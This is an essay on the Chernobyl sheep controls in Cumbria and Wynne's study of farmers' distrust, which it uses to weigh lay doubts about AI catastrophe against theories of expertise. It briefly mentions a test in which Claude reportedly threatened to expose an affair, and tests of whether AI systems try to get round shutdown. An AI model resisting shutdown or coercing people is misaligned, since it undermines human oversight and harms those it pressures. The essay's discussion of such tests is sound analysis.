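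The three-week figure came from reasonable arithmetic, but it wrongly assumed that the lambs would take in no more caesium. A lamb eating only clean grass gets rid of about half the caesium in its body every 12 days. If it starts with an amount C, it has C × (½)^(t/12) left after t days, or about 30% after 21 days. On that reckoning, any lamb that began the ban below about 3,400 becquerels per kilogram would end it below 1,000.

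The scientists expected the grass to be clean because they assumed caesium would behave as it does in alkaline clay. Clay binds caesium chemically, so once rain has washed the fallout off the leaves and into the ground, it stays there, and each lamb gets a single dose. The fells have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass takes it up through its roots and the lambs eat it again. According to Wynne, researchers had studied how caesium sinks through peat and washes away with it, but not whether it stays chemically available to plants, and the government's advisers applied the clay model to the fells without noticing that it might not fit.

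Scientists may not all have made this mistake. Some ecologists later told Wynne's team that they had known about the problem and told the government, whose advisory system favoured physicists' ways of thinking and ignored the ecologists. Wynne calls the question of who knew "extremely complex" and leaves it open.

At the end of the three weeks, levels were still too high. An order of 24 July, described in Hansard (1986), freed some 280 holdings in south-west Cumbria and kept the ban in the remaining areas with no end date. By September the restricted part of Cumbria had shrunk from about 500 farms to a crescent of 150, and it shrank no further.

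Hill farmers depend on one crop of lambs a year and have to sell them before the valley grass runs out. From 18 August, a government scheme called Mark and Release let them sell contaminated sheep if the animals carried a paint mark. Nobody could slaughter a marked sheep until its caesium level had fallen. The mark drove prices down sharply, and lowland farmers bought the sheep cheaply, grazed them on clean grass until their caesium levels fell, and sold them at a large profit. The scientists, who still expected levels to fall soon, advised the hill farmers to wait. Those who did ran up extra costs and then lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

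By early 1987 only 468 holdings in Cumbria and North Wales were still under restriction. Then in the spring government monitors found caesium in the new growth and in the sheep that ate it, and ministers restricted parts of North Wales and Scotland again. Hansard's *Food Protection (Emergency Prohibitions) (England) Order 1987* (1987) records that in November a junior minister, Baroness Trumpington, told the Lords that "anything with peat is a likely source" and that scientists were still experimenting to predict the future. In February 1988 Hansard (1988) records a question about a report by landowners in North Wales, who thought the restrictions might have to last 30 years. That was a far better forecast than the ministry's, though the landowners may have got it from a scientist, since the half-life of caesium-137 is roughly 30 years.

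The controls ended on 1 June 2012, after 26 years. *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012), a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency, reports that they originally covered some 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep, and that only 8 farms in Cumbria and 327 in North Wales were still restricted by the end. Ministers revoked the underlying orders that November, according to the agency. Caesium remained, and a few sheep still exceeded 1,000 becquerels. The agency dropped the controls because it calculated that people who ate a great deal of the lamb would receive at most about 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year from it, against a reference level of 1.

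### What the farmers knew

The farmers knew about sheep, grass and weather, but they did not predict the trouble with the peat. The scientists' ignorance of what the farmers knew damaged the scientists' own standing at least as much as the failed forecast did.

Officials advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner pasture of the valley floor while they waited for caesium levels to fall. The chemistry was sound. Howard and Beresford (1989), in *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem*, found that caesium in sheep on a farm in the affected part of west Cumbria declined once the sheep came down onto the farm's enclosed land. But hill farms have very little valley grass, less than the officials assumed, and one farmer said that it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Another explained that selling twenty lambs leaves more grazing for the next twenty, which then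 fatten faster, whereas keeping them all spoils the whole crop and next year's as well. Farmers did use the valley land. By Wearne's account, in 2012 at least 67% of restricted farms were fattening sheep on improved pasture before slaughter.

Another official expected contamination levels to go down when the sheep were eating bought-in feed, and mentioned straw. "I've never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw as fodder," said a farmer, who concluded that such people knew nothing about anything. The government was advising the farmers on both fodder and isotopes, and they could check only the advice about fodder. Judging advice one can't check by advice one can is a sensible rule when there is nothing better to go on, though the farmer's conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because someone can be ignorant of fodder and know a great deal about isotopes.

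The most cited episode in Wynne's paper is about bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it at different rates on fenced plots of fellside to see whether sheep grazing there would take up less caesium. The farmers told them that hill sheep roam over open ground, with no fences even between farms, and that penned sheep would "waste", or lose condition, and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored this advice. Wynne writes that they later quietly abandoned the experiments for the reasons the farmers had given.

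The published results make this look less clear-cut. *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs* (Beresford, Lamb and colleagues, 1989) reports that caesium fell in sheep on treated pasture, but that ewes on pasture with repeated applications lost 18% of their body weight and ate 39% less. Wynne objects in a note that the paper attributes the loss to the bentonite and ignores the fence. But the trial also had sheep on untreated land, and if the fence were the cause, those sheep ought to have lost weight too. Beresford and colleagues mention weight loss only for the repeated dose, which suggests that the ewes disliked the treated grass. The farmers were surely right that a fenced trial couldn't show what would happen on an open fell, but it is doubtful that they were right about why the ewes grew thin. Hansard (1988) also shows that the ministry did not give up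 on bentonite at once. In January 1988 it still described the mineral as one way of lowering caesium, while admitting that it had no practicable method of using it generally.

Farmers also watched the scientists at work. To monitor a live sheep, somebody has to hold a radiation counter against its backside, and sheep jump about. One farmer described a day when 13 or 14 animals failed, the official tested those again, and only three failed the second time. "It makes you wonder a bit," the farmer said. He was right to wonder, because if readings are noisy, retesting only the failures will nearly always lower their number, while sheep that passed by luck are not retested. The scheme seems to have worked despite this weakness, since inspectors monitored more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses in 1989 and found none above the limit, according to Nisbet. But the farmers had learned that an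 official figure could depend on how still a sheep stood, which nobody had mentioned at the public meetings.

### Where the caesium came from

Sellafield, a huge nuclear complex on the Cumbrian coast formerly called Windscale, is close to the crescent of farms that stayed under restriction. It stores and reprocesses spent nuclear fuel and is by far the biggest employer in the area. In 1957 one of its reactors caught fire, and the smoke carried caesium and iodine over much the same hills where the Chernobyl rain later fell. Farmers nearby had to pour away their milk for weeks. The authorities kept much about the fire secret for decades.

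Many farmers told the interviewers, but seldom anyone else, that the caesium on their land had come from Sellafield. They cited how close their land was to the plant and remembered the 1957 fire there. They also reasoned that scientists who had twice been confidently wrong about how long the contamination would last might be wrong about its source too. When they asked the ministry for measurements taken on the fell tops before Chernobyl, they received figures from after the accident, then figures for the coastal strip. *137Cs uptake by sheep grazing tidally-inundated and inland pastures* describes studies of caesium in sheep near the plant before Chernobyl, but these were done on a saltmarsh in 1982 and on pastures close to the perimeter in 1984. The farmers took the lack of data from the fells to mean that the ministry was either hiding something or had never taken measurements there.

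One farmer had noticed that steam from the plant's cooling towers drifted against the fells just below the tops, where the hot spots were. This was poor evidence that the plant had caused them, because cooling tower steam is normally clean water vapour. But Wynne points out that scientists thought low cloud and mist could deposit a good deal of radioactivity on hills.

The scientists' answer relied on the ratio between two forms of caesium. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years and caesium-134 has one of about two years (Wynne's paper mistakenly gives less than one), so the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 rises as the material ages. It was about 2 to 1 in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about 10 to 1 in typical material from Sellafield, where fuel usually waits for years before reprocessing. Caesium from the 1957 fire had lost practically all its caesium-134 by 1986. Chaplow,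 in *Post-Chernobyl UK radiocaesium surveys*, gives the same 2 to 1 for Chernobyl and describes the ratio as a way to tell old deposits from new.

When an MP asked on 20 June whether the contamination was connected to British nuclear sites, Jopling replied that the ratio in the lambs was characteristic of Chernobyl and "not characteristic of anything to do with Sellafield". For at least a year, nearly all the scientists involved repeated this at public meetings without qualification. Officials later admitted that only about 50% of the caesium they had observed came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the Windscale fire.

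Later research supports the admission. Beresford, Howard and colleagues (1992) sampled two restricted sites in west Cumbria at the end of 1989 for *The uptake by vegetation of Chernobyl and aged radiocaesium*. Old deposits contain almost no caesium-134, so any in a sample must be from Chernobyl. The researchers took Chernobyl fallout to have had 0.53 units of caesium-134 for each unit of caesium-137, so a sample with about 0.27, corrected for decay since 1986, would be half Chernobyl and half older material. At one site 59% of the caesium-137 was old, and at the other 44%. Both sites were known to have received heavy deposits from the Windscale fire and from weapons tests. The ratio can't distinguish these two sources because both had lost their caesium-134.

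Jopling may still have been right about the lambs. In June 1986 they were eating grass that had just received fresh fallout, and new caesium at first passed into plants more readily than the older caesium, which was in the ground, some of it well below the surface. But this did not mean that Sellafield had played no part in contaminating the fells. By the end of 1989 the old caesium in the top four centimetres of soil was entering plants about as easily as the new, so it was presumably helping to keep sheep above the limit.

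The farmers were therefore right that a good part of the caesium was already there and that the plant's history had contributed to it. In 1989 the government said that the 1957 fire had significantly raised levels in Cumbria, though it called the contribution of other British nuclear activity to the soil negligible (Hansard, 1989). One farmer had suspected that the fire was "maybe much more serious than they gave out", and Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) reports a re-estimate that doubled the amount of radioactive material released.

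Other suspicions remain unproven. Wynne has no evidence for some farmers' belief that the authorities had measured the fells, hidden the results and waited for a foreign accident to blame. The paper also does not establish that routine discharges contaminated the high ground, although a television programme revealed in 1990 that the reactor had been releasing uncontrolled emissions through its stack for some time before it caught fire. Anyone who held that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl was wrong. The crescent on the map was also weaker evidence than it looked, because Wales began with about 5,100 restricted farms to England's 1,670, by Nisbet's figures, and had nearly all the farms still restricted in 2012. Rain and peat explain the Welsh restrictions without any contribution from Sellafield.

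If a team had carried out a gap analysis in the summer of 1986, using an expert model drawn up by the ministry's scientists, it would have recorded "I still think it was here before" as a misconception and written a leaflet explaining the isotope ratio. Two years later, the farmer who said it would have had good reason to distrust that leaflet.

### Why the farmers answered a question about isotopes with a story about a fire

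When the interviewers asked farmers why they doubted the isotope evidence, many of them talked about 1957. The interviewers realised only later that this was an answer to their question. The farmers were explaining why they did not trust the people presenting the evidence.

Wynne builds the paper's theory on exchanges like this. He argues that people always judge information about a risk together with its source, its consequences for their work, and the history behind it. By 1992 many researchers accepted that trust mattered as much as understanding. Wynne goes further, arguing that trust comes from social relationships, from whom people depend on and identify with, so a communicator can't simply add it to a message. The farmers saw themselves as specialists in a difficult craft they had learned from their parents. Officials treated one farm as much like another and ignored what farmers told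 them about their own sheep, which threatened the farmers' standing as specialists whatever the officials said about caesium.

Relationships also explain why the farmers kept their suspicions quiet and refused to voice them to the media. Neighbours and close relatives worked at Sellafield, and the farmers both distrusted the plant and needed to believe that it was in good hands. "We can't argue with them, but you can think your own ideas," said one. Wynne notes that an attitude survey could easily have recorded such people as "don't knows". Some of the people who choose the middle option in AI polls may well be keeping similar doubts to themselves.

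Wynne draws seven questions from the interviews that lay people use to judge science. The doubts about AI in the table are invented illustrations. Whether any of them is justified depends on evidence about predictions, everyday use and company motives, which the Cumbrian case can't provide.

| Wynne's question | Cumbrian example | A matching doubt about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the knowledge work? | Predictions failed | "They've been predicting this for decades and we're still here." |
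| Do the experts' claims take account of other knowledge? | Scientists monitored sheep without considering where on the fells they had grazed | "They never ask the people who have to use it at work." |
| Does the experts' practice take account of other knowledge? | Scientists ran field trials that farmers expected to fail | "They only get it to misbehave in made-up tests." |
| Is the form of the knowledge recognisable, as well as the content? | Statements were too certain and treated all farms alike | "Nobody can put a percentage on the end of the world." |
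| Are the experts open to criticism? | They did not admit mistakes | "When the date goes by, they just pick another one." |
| Whom are the experts tied to? | Farmers saw ministry scientists as serving the government's interests | "The people warning us are the ones selling it." |
| What related experience do people bring with them? | Farmers connected Chernobyl with the Windscale fire, and the scientists did not | "It's the people who said social media would bring us together." |

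Only "Does the knowledge work?" bears directly on whether a claim is true. The questions about ignored knowledge bear on it indirectly, because an expert who leaves out relevant facts is more likely to be wrong. The others are about whether to trust the experts.

The farmers soon learned to apply these tests to each institution rather than to science in general. They thought well of the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, whose scientists lived nearby, listened, and admitted what they did not know. The farmers did not object to uncertainty, which they dealt with every year. A farmers' union representative told the interviewers, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

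### Doubting reassurance and doubting alarm

The Cumbrian farmers are in one respect an odd model for people who doubt AI catastrophe. The farmers mostly doubted reassurances that the problem would soon be over and that the nearby plant had nothing to do with it, whereas people who say that AI won't destroy humanity are doubting an alarm. A closer modern counterpart is someone who doesn't believe a company when it says its AI is under control. Many people feel this way, and as the overlap in the Quinnipiac figures showed, most of those who distrust the companies' leaders also worry about human survival. If the farmers' example supports either position in the argument about AI, it is probably that of the worried.

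The direction of a doubt also affects how far wishful thinking could explain it. The farmers suspected an old, hidden contamination from Sellafield even though, as Wynne notes, this was against their economic interests, since such contamination would have been a longer-standing blight on their land. By contrast, nearly everyone would like it to be false that AI will kill everybody. This is no evidence that people who doubt it are mistaken, but it means that one reason for taking the farmers' suspicion seriously does not apply to doubts about AI catastrophe.

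On the other hand, none of Wynne's seven questions refers to reassurance. Experts can be too certain that a danger exists as easily as that it doesn't, and people who raise alarms can also refuse to admit mistakes. Even in the Cumbrian affair, a lay person might reasonably have doubted the alarm over the meat. Baroness Trumpington told the Lords in 1987 that the limit of 1,000 becquerels per kilogram was a tenth of the figure Britain's radiation advisers had published for sheep meat, and that a person who ate lamb at that level for a year would receive about as much radiation as from one chest X-ray. Wearne wrote in 2012 that the limit had never marked the point at which meat became unsafe to eat, though many people thought it had.

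A farmer who said in 1986 that the lamb wouldn't hurt anybody would therefore have been more or less right, and would have been objecting to a restriction that was ruining farms. None of the farmers Wynne quotes says this. When the agency proposed to lift the controls, several farmers, most of them Welsh, wanted to keep them. They accepted that the meat was safe but feared that shoppers might not believe it. Lay people can be right to doubt an alarm, but showing this would take cases other than the doubts Wynne collected.

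### First-hand knowledge and quick answers

The farmers had spent their lives with hill sheep, and the closer a question was to that experience, the more reliable their judgments were. They were right about valley grass and straw. They were partly right about where the caesium came from, though they mixed good arguments with bad ones. Wynne reports no view of theirs on how caesium moves through peat. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans later used the case in their argument about which lay people count as experts, and on what subjects.

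Most people who doubt AI catastrophe don't have experience of the subject comparable to the farmers'. They may have learned a good deal about current systems and their failings from using chatbots every day for years. But warnings of AI catastrophe are usually about much more capable systems, which nobody has worked with, including the people who give the warnings.

Lay experience could be as relevant to parts of the argument as the farmers' was. A story in which an AI system takes over a country's electricity supply depends on assumptions about how electricity supplies work. A control-room engineer may know of a manual switch that the story's author has never heard of, or may know that the switch is broken. This knowledge is roughly comparable to the farmers' knowledge of valley grass, and a team that drew up an expert model without asking the engineer would repeat the ministry's mistake.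 The engineer's opinion on how clever AI will become does not deserve the same weight.

Each side of the AI debate can accuse the other of the scientists' error about the soil. The scientists took a model that worked on clay and applied it to Cumbria's soil without checking that the important property was the same. Someone who doubts AI catastrophe can say that those who warn of it make the same mistake when they draw conclusions about powerful future systems from contrived tests on present ones. Those who warn of it can answer that "we've always been able to switch it off" is based on machines that had no ability to plan, so it may not apply to ones that do. Either argument might be correct, and the Cumbrian case cannot settle the question.

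Events soon settled the dispute in Cumbria. The three-week forecast failed in three weeks. Any farmer could count the days until the valley grass ran out, and by the spring of 1987 monitors could see that caesium was coming back in the new growth. The claim that AI won't cause a catastrophe in the 2040s can't be checked that quickly. Each quiet year is also only weak evidence for it, because people who expect a catastrophe once systems are far more capable expect quiet years first. But predictions about what AI will be able to do by a given date can be checked when that date arrives.

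Checking things together also helped to repair relations. Nisbet, who co-wrote a 1999 review of alternatives to the controls and so is not an outsider to the story, describes how farmers helped the monitoring teams, discussed the readings with them and came to accept the surveys that released whole farms. Deep mistrust of central government remained. AI catastrophe has no equivalent of a reading on a sheep, but some of the component claims could be tested in front of doubters, such as whether a given system will try to get round a shutdown. A sceptic who helped to design the test, and could object beforehand if it seemed contrived, might learn more from it than from a leaflet, and the researchers might learn something from the objections.

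### The critics, and what Wynne would probably reply

The biologist Lewis Wolpert was not impressed by the study. In *Woolly thinking in the field* (Times Higher Education, 1996), he reviewed a book that Wynne had co-edited, in which the Cumbrian case was apparently the model for the rest. Wolpert asked whether the case was "much more than a typical local authority conflict" and why there were no interviews with scientists. He also complained that the book confused science, as a body of reliable knowledge, with what governments and companies do with it.

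The complaint about interviews does not hold for the 1992 paper, whose notes list scientists and ministry officials among the people interviewed. It still has some merit, because the paper includes long, often funny quotations from the farmers but shows the ministry's scientists mainly as the farmers saw them. Readers learn how the forecast looked to the farmers, but very little about how the forecasters became so sure of it.

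Wolpert also asks whether this was just a quarrel with a remote authority. Wynne might happily say yes, since his paper is about how authorities lose people's trust, and the ministry scientists who defended ministry policy at public meetings were part of the authority. But Wolpert's point about science and its uses is a good one. The chemistry of caesium in clay was correct, and the mistake was to apply it to peat and announce the result as certain.

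The Cumbrian case shows that lay doubts can contain knowledge experts lack, but not how often they do. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* (2000), which tried out Wynne's scheme on a local dispute about an air-quality model, noted that cases of local people knowing better than experts had become "favored sites" for research. Scholars have less reason to write up a village that wrongly suspected its local factory.

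A harder problem for calling the doubts knowledge is that the farmers' beliefs can't all be true. Some accused the scientists of having known all along that the contamination would last, and some accused them of having had no idea. Wynne recognizes that these accusations contradict each other if taken literally, but replies that the farmers were defending their identity and that we should look for consistency at that level. This may be a good account of what the farmers were doing, but it doesn't help determine whether there was a cover-up, since at most one of the accusations can be right about any particular scientist.

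Wynne would probably reply to most of these objections, and to the differences between sheep and AI, that his lesson was about how institutions should behave, not that lay people are right. He himself writes that some of the farmers' views rested on "probably unrealistic ideas" of what science could do in an emergency. He wants institutions to say how uncertain they are and what their knowledge depends on, and to accept criticism from people outside the profession who have to live with the results. This applies as much to institutions that warn as to those that reassure. On this view, a company or campaign that warns of AI catastrophe should examine its own conduct before looking for errors in the people who don't believe it.

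The advice to admit mistakes and listen to the public is good whoever is right, so it can't show that a doubt is knowledge. If the ministry had admitted its mistakes in July 1986 and listened to every farmer in the valley, it would have deserved more trust, but steam from the cooling towers would still have been a bad explanation of the hot spots.

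## The case for asking what kind of expertise lies behind a doubt

A person can know a lot about one part of a question and nothing special about the rest. The farmers who knew how quickly sheep would strip a valley field had no particular knowledge of peat chemistry. This leaves room for a middle view of doubts about AI catastrophe, on which some doubters know something relevant, and we have to find out what they know and whether their doubt depends on it before deciding how much weight to give it.

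Most of this view's terms come from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who developed them partly by rereading Wynne's account of the farmers.

### Experts without certificates

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, start from a dilemma that governments face when a technical matter affects the public. Leaving the decision to experts invites popular opposition, but putting it to the widest possible vote risks paralysis. Studies like Wynne's had shown that people without scientific qualifications could have something to contribute. Collins and Evans accepted this, but thought it left open how far participation in technical decisions should go, which they call the Problem of Extension. A sociologist who can't say where expertise stops has no grounds for listening to a hill farmer while ignoring an astrologer.

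They treat expertise as a real skill that people gain through experience in a specialised field, with or without a certificate. They derive its levels from their own work as sociologists. A sociologist who starts studying gravitational-wave physicists has no expertise in the physics. With enough time among the physicists, the sociologist may gain interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with them and analyse what they do. Sociologists rarely gain contributory expertise, which is enough to add something to the physics. In AI, a researcher who trains large models has contributory expertise, and a journalist who has covered the laboratories for ten years may have interactional expertise.

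By this standard the farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep, in some respects more than the ministry's scientists had. Collins and Evans therefore refuse to call them lay people. They also drop the phrase "lay expertise" because they think it is contradictory and likely to suggest that anyone might be an expert. On their reading, Wynne had described two groups of specialists, one of which had no formal qualifications. That makes the case poor evidence that the public at large knows better than scientists, though many people had used it that way.

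The farmers had no interactional expertise in radiation science, so they couldn't put their points in terms the ministry would recognise. Collins and Evans place the burden on the scientists, who could have tried to learn from the farmers, because two groups can pool their knowledge if just one of them understands the other. Otherwise, the farmers needed a go-between fluent in both subjects, such as a Greenpeace scientist. AIDS activists in San Francisco learned the language of the research themselves, and the scientists running the treatment trials then let them into the discussion.

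A right to be heard doesn't depend on knowledge. Suppose a group of London financiers had bought the Cumbrian sheep farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have owned the sheep and had a right to a say in what happened to them, but only the farmers would have known about sheep. Everyone has a stake in whether AI kills a large share of humanity, so every doubter has a right to be heard, but that right is not evidence that the doubter knows anything about AI.

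Collins and Evans go too far when they credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland because Sellafield had stood nearby since soon after the Second World War. The farmers had no instruments, and nobody can see or taste caesium. A farmer who overgrazes a field finds out within days, but thirty years of farming next to Sellafield would not have shown anyone how much caesium was in a lamb. Experience probably makes people experts only in matters where they can find out that they were wrong, and the same limit applies to claims of experience with AI.

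### Judging the speaker

People who can't judge a claim can often judge the person making it. Collins and Evans call this "discrimination." It includes asking whether a speaker seems honest, is consistent, has made unreliable claims before, or has a worrying amount to gain from the claim.

They describe a common form of it and a local form. With the common form, nearly everyone can tell that astrology is not a science. In 2002, by their account, most reasonably literate people also knew that cold fusion had failed, because they had learned from the news that mainstream scientists had rejected it. Yet they understood cold fusion far less well than its co-founder, Martin Fleischmann, who still believed in it. The local form takes longer to acquire. Years of dealing with the Sellafield authorities had taught the farmers to question statements that would have sounded convincing to a visitor.

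The ability to judge between experts doesn't extend to judging the evidence itself. In July 1984, in front of invited spectators and television cameras, Britain's electricity board crashed a speeding train into a flask of the type used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said that anyone who wasn't convinced by this never would be. Other experts thought the test was much weaker than Marshall claimed, because the organisers had removed the wheels of the flask's wagon, which could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and there were no rails beyond the point of collision that could have pierced the flask.

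That December, American agencies crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 carrying a fuel additive meant to prevent fires. The plane burned spectacularly, and the newspapers called the additive a failure. Specialists pointed out that a steel pylon had entered an engine, that some passengers could have escaped, and that unburned fuel had helped to cool the flames at first. Viewers could not have known this. But they seemed to find Sir Walter unconvincing, so they may have been better at judging the speaker than the test.

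AI developers and their critics both stage demonstrations, and both kinds are hard for outsiders to interpret. Someone who sees only a headline about Claude threatening to expose an affair can't tell what constraints the researchers had built into the test. That person may be a better judge of whether the company is showing off than of what the test proved.

The public can also misjudge speakers. Collins and Evans mention American citizens' groups that campaigned for Laetrile, a supposed cancer cure, and British parents who were then refusing the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of an alleged link with autism that had almost no support among scientists.

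### Who decides what the question is

Collins and Evans divide a decision into a technical part, where people contribute according to what they know, and a political part, where they contribute because they have a stake. Wynne objected to their approach in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) and again in 2008. In his view, the choice of question is important, and someone has already made it by the time the technical part begins.

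*Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (Wynne, 2008) discusses the example of genetically modified crops. Officials defined the issue as one of scientific risk, but many people also cared about who owned and controlled the science, and whether scientists were exaggerating what they could predict. When the public disagreed with the experts, officials assumed that it had misunderstood the risk, which brought back the deficit model after everyone had renounced it. Wynne holds that deciding what the issue is "is not a specialist issue", and that every citizen may take part. He summarizes his view as "publics know better than you think they do", but he is not claiming that every citizen can estimate the chance of a reactor accident, although some of his critics read him that way.

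This bears on the largest group of doubters in the Rethink Priorities study, the 36% who said that other problems matter more. A person who brushes aside extinction to talk about jobs may understand the warning but disagree about which problems should come first. Wynne is right that machine learning researchers have no special authority on that question, and people may reasonably care more about other problems. But their priorities don't change the chance of a catastrophe.

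The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Collins and Evans write that when a science is unsettled, experts may have been working on questions that don't match the public's concerns. They also describe "historical" sciences, which study one-off trends and whose practitioners can't be expected to agree soon. Some of these are also "reflexive", because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. Their example was global warming, which no longer fits well because climate scientists came to agree on the basic facts. Forecasts of AI catastrophe fit the description better. In such cases, Collins and Evans say, knowledge of politics, regulation and social life belongs in the technical part of the decision, alongside natural science.

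People still dispute whether anyone can cleanly separate the technical part from the political part, and with AI one can see why Wynne doubts it. Suppose government offices come to rely on AI systems little by little, until no official could do the work without them. Whether humanity has then permanently lost control depends partly on what people want control for, and engineers can't decide that for everyone else. Once people have agreed on what would count as losing control, however, how likely it is to happen is mostly a technical question again, and Collins and Evans's division becomes useful.

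Durant (2008), in *Accounting for expertise*, criticised Wynne on different grounds. He argued that scholars in this field had closed the gap in understanding between experts and the public but opened another by portraying the public as reflexive, meaning able to examine its own assumptions, and experts as unreflexive. Durant took Wynne to mean that the two groups differ in kind, which would be implausible.

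Wynne answered that he had meant a difference in circumstances. He suggested, as he had in a footnote, that people with more power examine themselves less. A farmer with a brother at Sellafield had to live with his conflicting loyalties, whereas the ministry could deny any conflict. Wynne also distinguishes research science, where scientists constantly challenge each other, from science that governments use as a source of authority.

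This seems a good answer to Durant, but it makes it harder to cite Wynne in defence of doubters as such. If power is what matters, being a lay person does not in itself count in a doubter's favour. President Trump is a layman on AI, but under Wynne's rule that does not strengthen the "hoax" remark. The rule does not favour the head of an AI company either, but a campaigner with a small budget and a frightened postgraduate have as little power as most doubters. Wynne also generalised the rule from cases chosen because an institution was being overbearing.

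### A novice facing two experts

Philosophers who study testimony, or belief based on what other people say, have approached the same problem from the listener's side. John Hardwig argued that laypeople's reliance on experts is necessarily blind, because they lack the experts' reasons. Tyler Burge held that we may accept what someone presents as true if we understand it and have no stronger reason against it. Neither position helps much when one computer scientist says that AI may kill everybody and another says that this is nonsense. Burge's rule gives a listener some reason to believe each of them, though they can't both be right.

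Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what evidence could help such a person, and lists five kinds:

- the arguments that the rival experts give, and how each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each
- what third parties think of each expert, including the bodies that award qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Novices can seldom follow expert arguments well enough to judge them directly, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as an indirect sign of who knows more, though he warns that a quick and polished manner can look like mastery. The sign is also weak if one side hasn't sent its best advocate, a problem with most public events about AI.

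As evidence that interests can bias experts, he cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that affects a whole field is harder for outsiders to spot. Researchers competing for money may all overstate the strength of their evidence, and a novice who asked experts about it would be asking those same researchers.

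Goldman's best-known point concerns numbers. Agreement among experts adds little when they aren't independent of one another, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose an expert would believe a certain claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 4, so a listener who began at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80%. When a second expert agrees, the listener should multiply the odds by another ratio:

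P(second agrees, given that the first believes it and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first believes it and it is false)

If the second expert is just as reliable and reached the view separately, this ratio is also 4, and the odds become 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second is a disciple who believes whatever the first believes, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 80%. A less devoted disciple who agrees 40% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, also adds nothing. Most real cases lie in between. A colleague who would agree 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% if it were false raises the odds to 6 to 1, or about 86%.

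In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, because disciples choose their teachers. If a careful person would follow only a competent teacher, then their choice of this one is some evidence of competence, and the ratio would be a little above 1. This adds weight to the opinions of careful followers, but not to those of people who follow whoever is famous or on their side.

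A hundred researchers who took their worries from the same few authors count for much less than a hundred separate judgements. The same is true of a hundred voters who took their doubts from one president.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if the novice has no idea how. A prediction that AI systems will be able to do a certain task by a certain year can be checked in the same way, but nobody could ever confirm a prediction of human extinction. At best, a listener can check a forecaster's earlier and smaller predictions and decide how far the forecaster's skill carries over.

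### Anderson's criteria

Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful than Goldman about what ordinary people can do. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that they can judge whom to believe even when they can't judge the science, and that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can do this easily. Her test case is global warming.

The first of her four criteria is expertise, which she ranks from people without relevant training, to scientists from other fields, to researchers active in the field, to the leaders whose findings others build on. The second is honesty, and its warning signs include conflicts of interest, past misconduct and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. The third, which she calls epistemic responsibility, is whether experts answer objections, share their data and submit to peer review before they go to the press.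 The fourth is consensus among the experts who meet the first three, which she tells people to look for in surveys, literature reviews and statements from bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. She says lay people should suspend judgement until there is a consensus.

This works fairly well for climate change, although American opinion still lagged behind the scientists, which Anderson attributes partly to the country's political culture. AI catastrophe is harder because her ranking requires knowing which field to rank. In 1986 Britain's advisers ranked physicists above ecologists, and somebody who had looked up the most distinguished radiation scientists would have trusted the wrong people about peat. The relevant field for AI catastrophe might be machine learning, AI safety, computer security or the study of how institutions fail. In Field's survey the few safety researchers and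 the many academics gave very different answers, so a novice's choice of field nearly settles the conclusion. Anderson's third criterion also fits badly. It counts against almost everybody, because AI researchers routinely publish before peer review and companies announce findings on their own websites.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a recent paper in this debate, accepts that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute for themselves, and is pessimistic about moving them reliably from doubt to a better justified judgement. This pessimism seems reasonable where the experts are evenly matched, because it takes some knowledge of a subject to tell a good answer to an objection from one that merely sounds good.

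If specialists do disagree about AI catastrophe, Anderson's most useful advice may be to suspend judgement, which means claiming neither that it will happen nor that it won't. A doubter who says "nobody knows" is following that advice and can still support precautions.

### Three doubters

The three people below are invented, but many real people have the kinds of experience they have.

The first is a translator who has watched AI enter the trade and says, "It still can't do my job properly, so I don't see it taking over the world." The translator knows where the software goes wrong in particular languages and subjects better than most of the people who built it. This is contributory expertise, and the translator gets quick feedback on these judgments because the mistakes are visible on the page. If a company announces that its system handles contracts as well as a professional does, the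 translator's disagreement deserves more weight than that of a machine learning professor who reads only one language.

The trouble is with the second half of the sentence. A system could handle German contracts badly and still be very good at breaking into computers. Anybody who has corrected machine translations for ten years has also seen the mistakes become much rarer, and that trend doesn't obviously favour the doubt.

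Experience of this sort may be most valuable on a question the translator hasn't raised: whether people would switch off an AI system that went wrong. The translator knows how people come to trust work they can't check, because a client who can't read German will accept a fluent translation that has lost the word "not". A call-centre worker may have watched an employer dismiss the staff who could do the job by hand, so that switching the system off would leave the phones unanswered. Both are reasons to doubt that "they'd just pull the plug". A team drawing up an expert model of how people lose control of AI ought to interview the call-centre worker.

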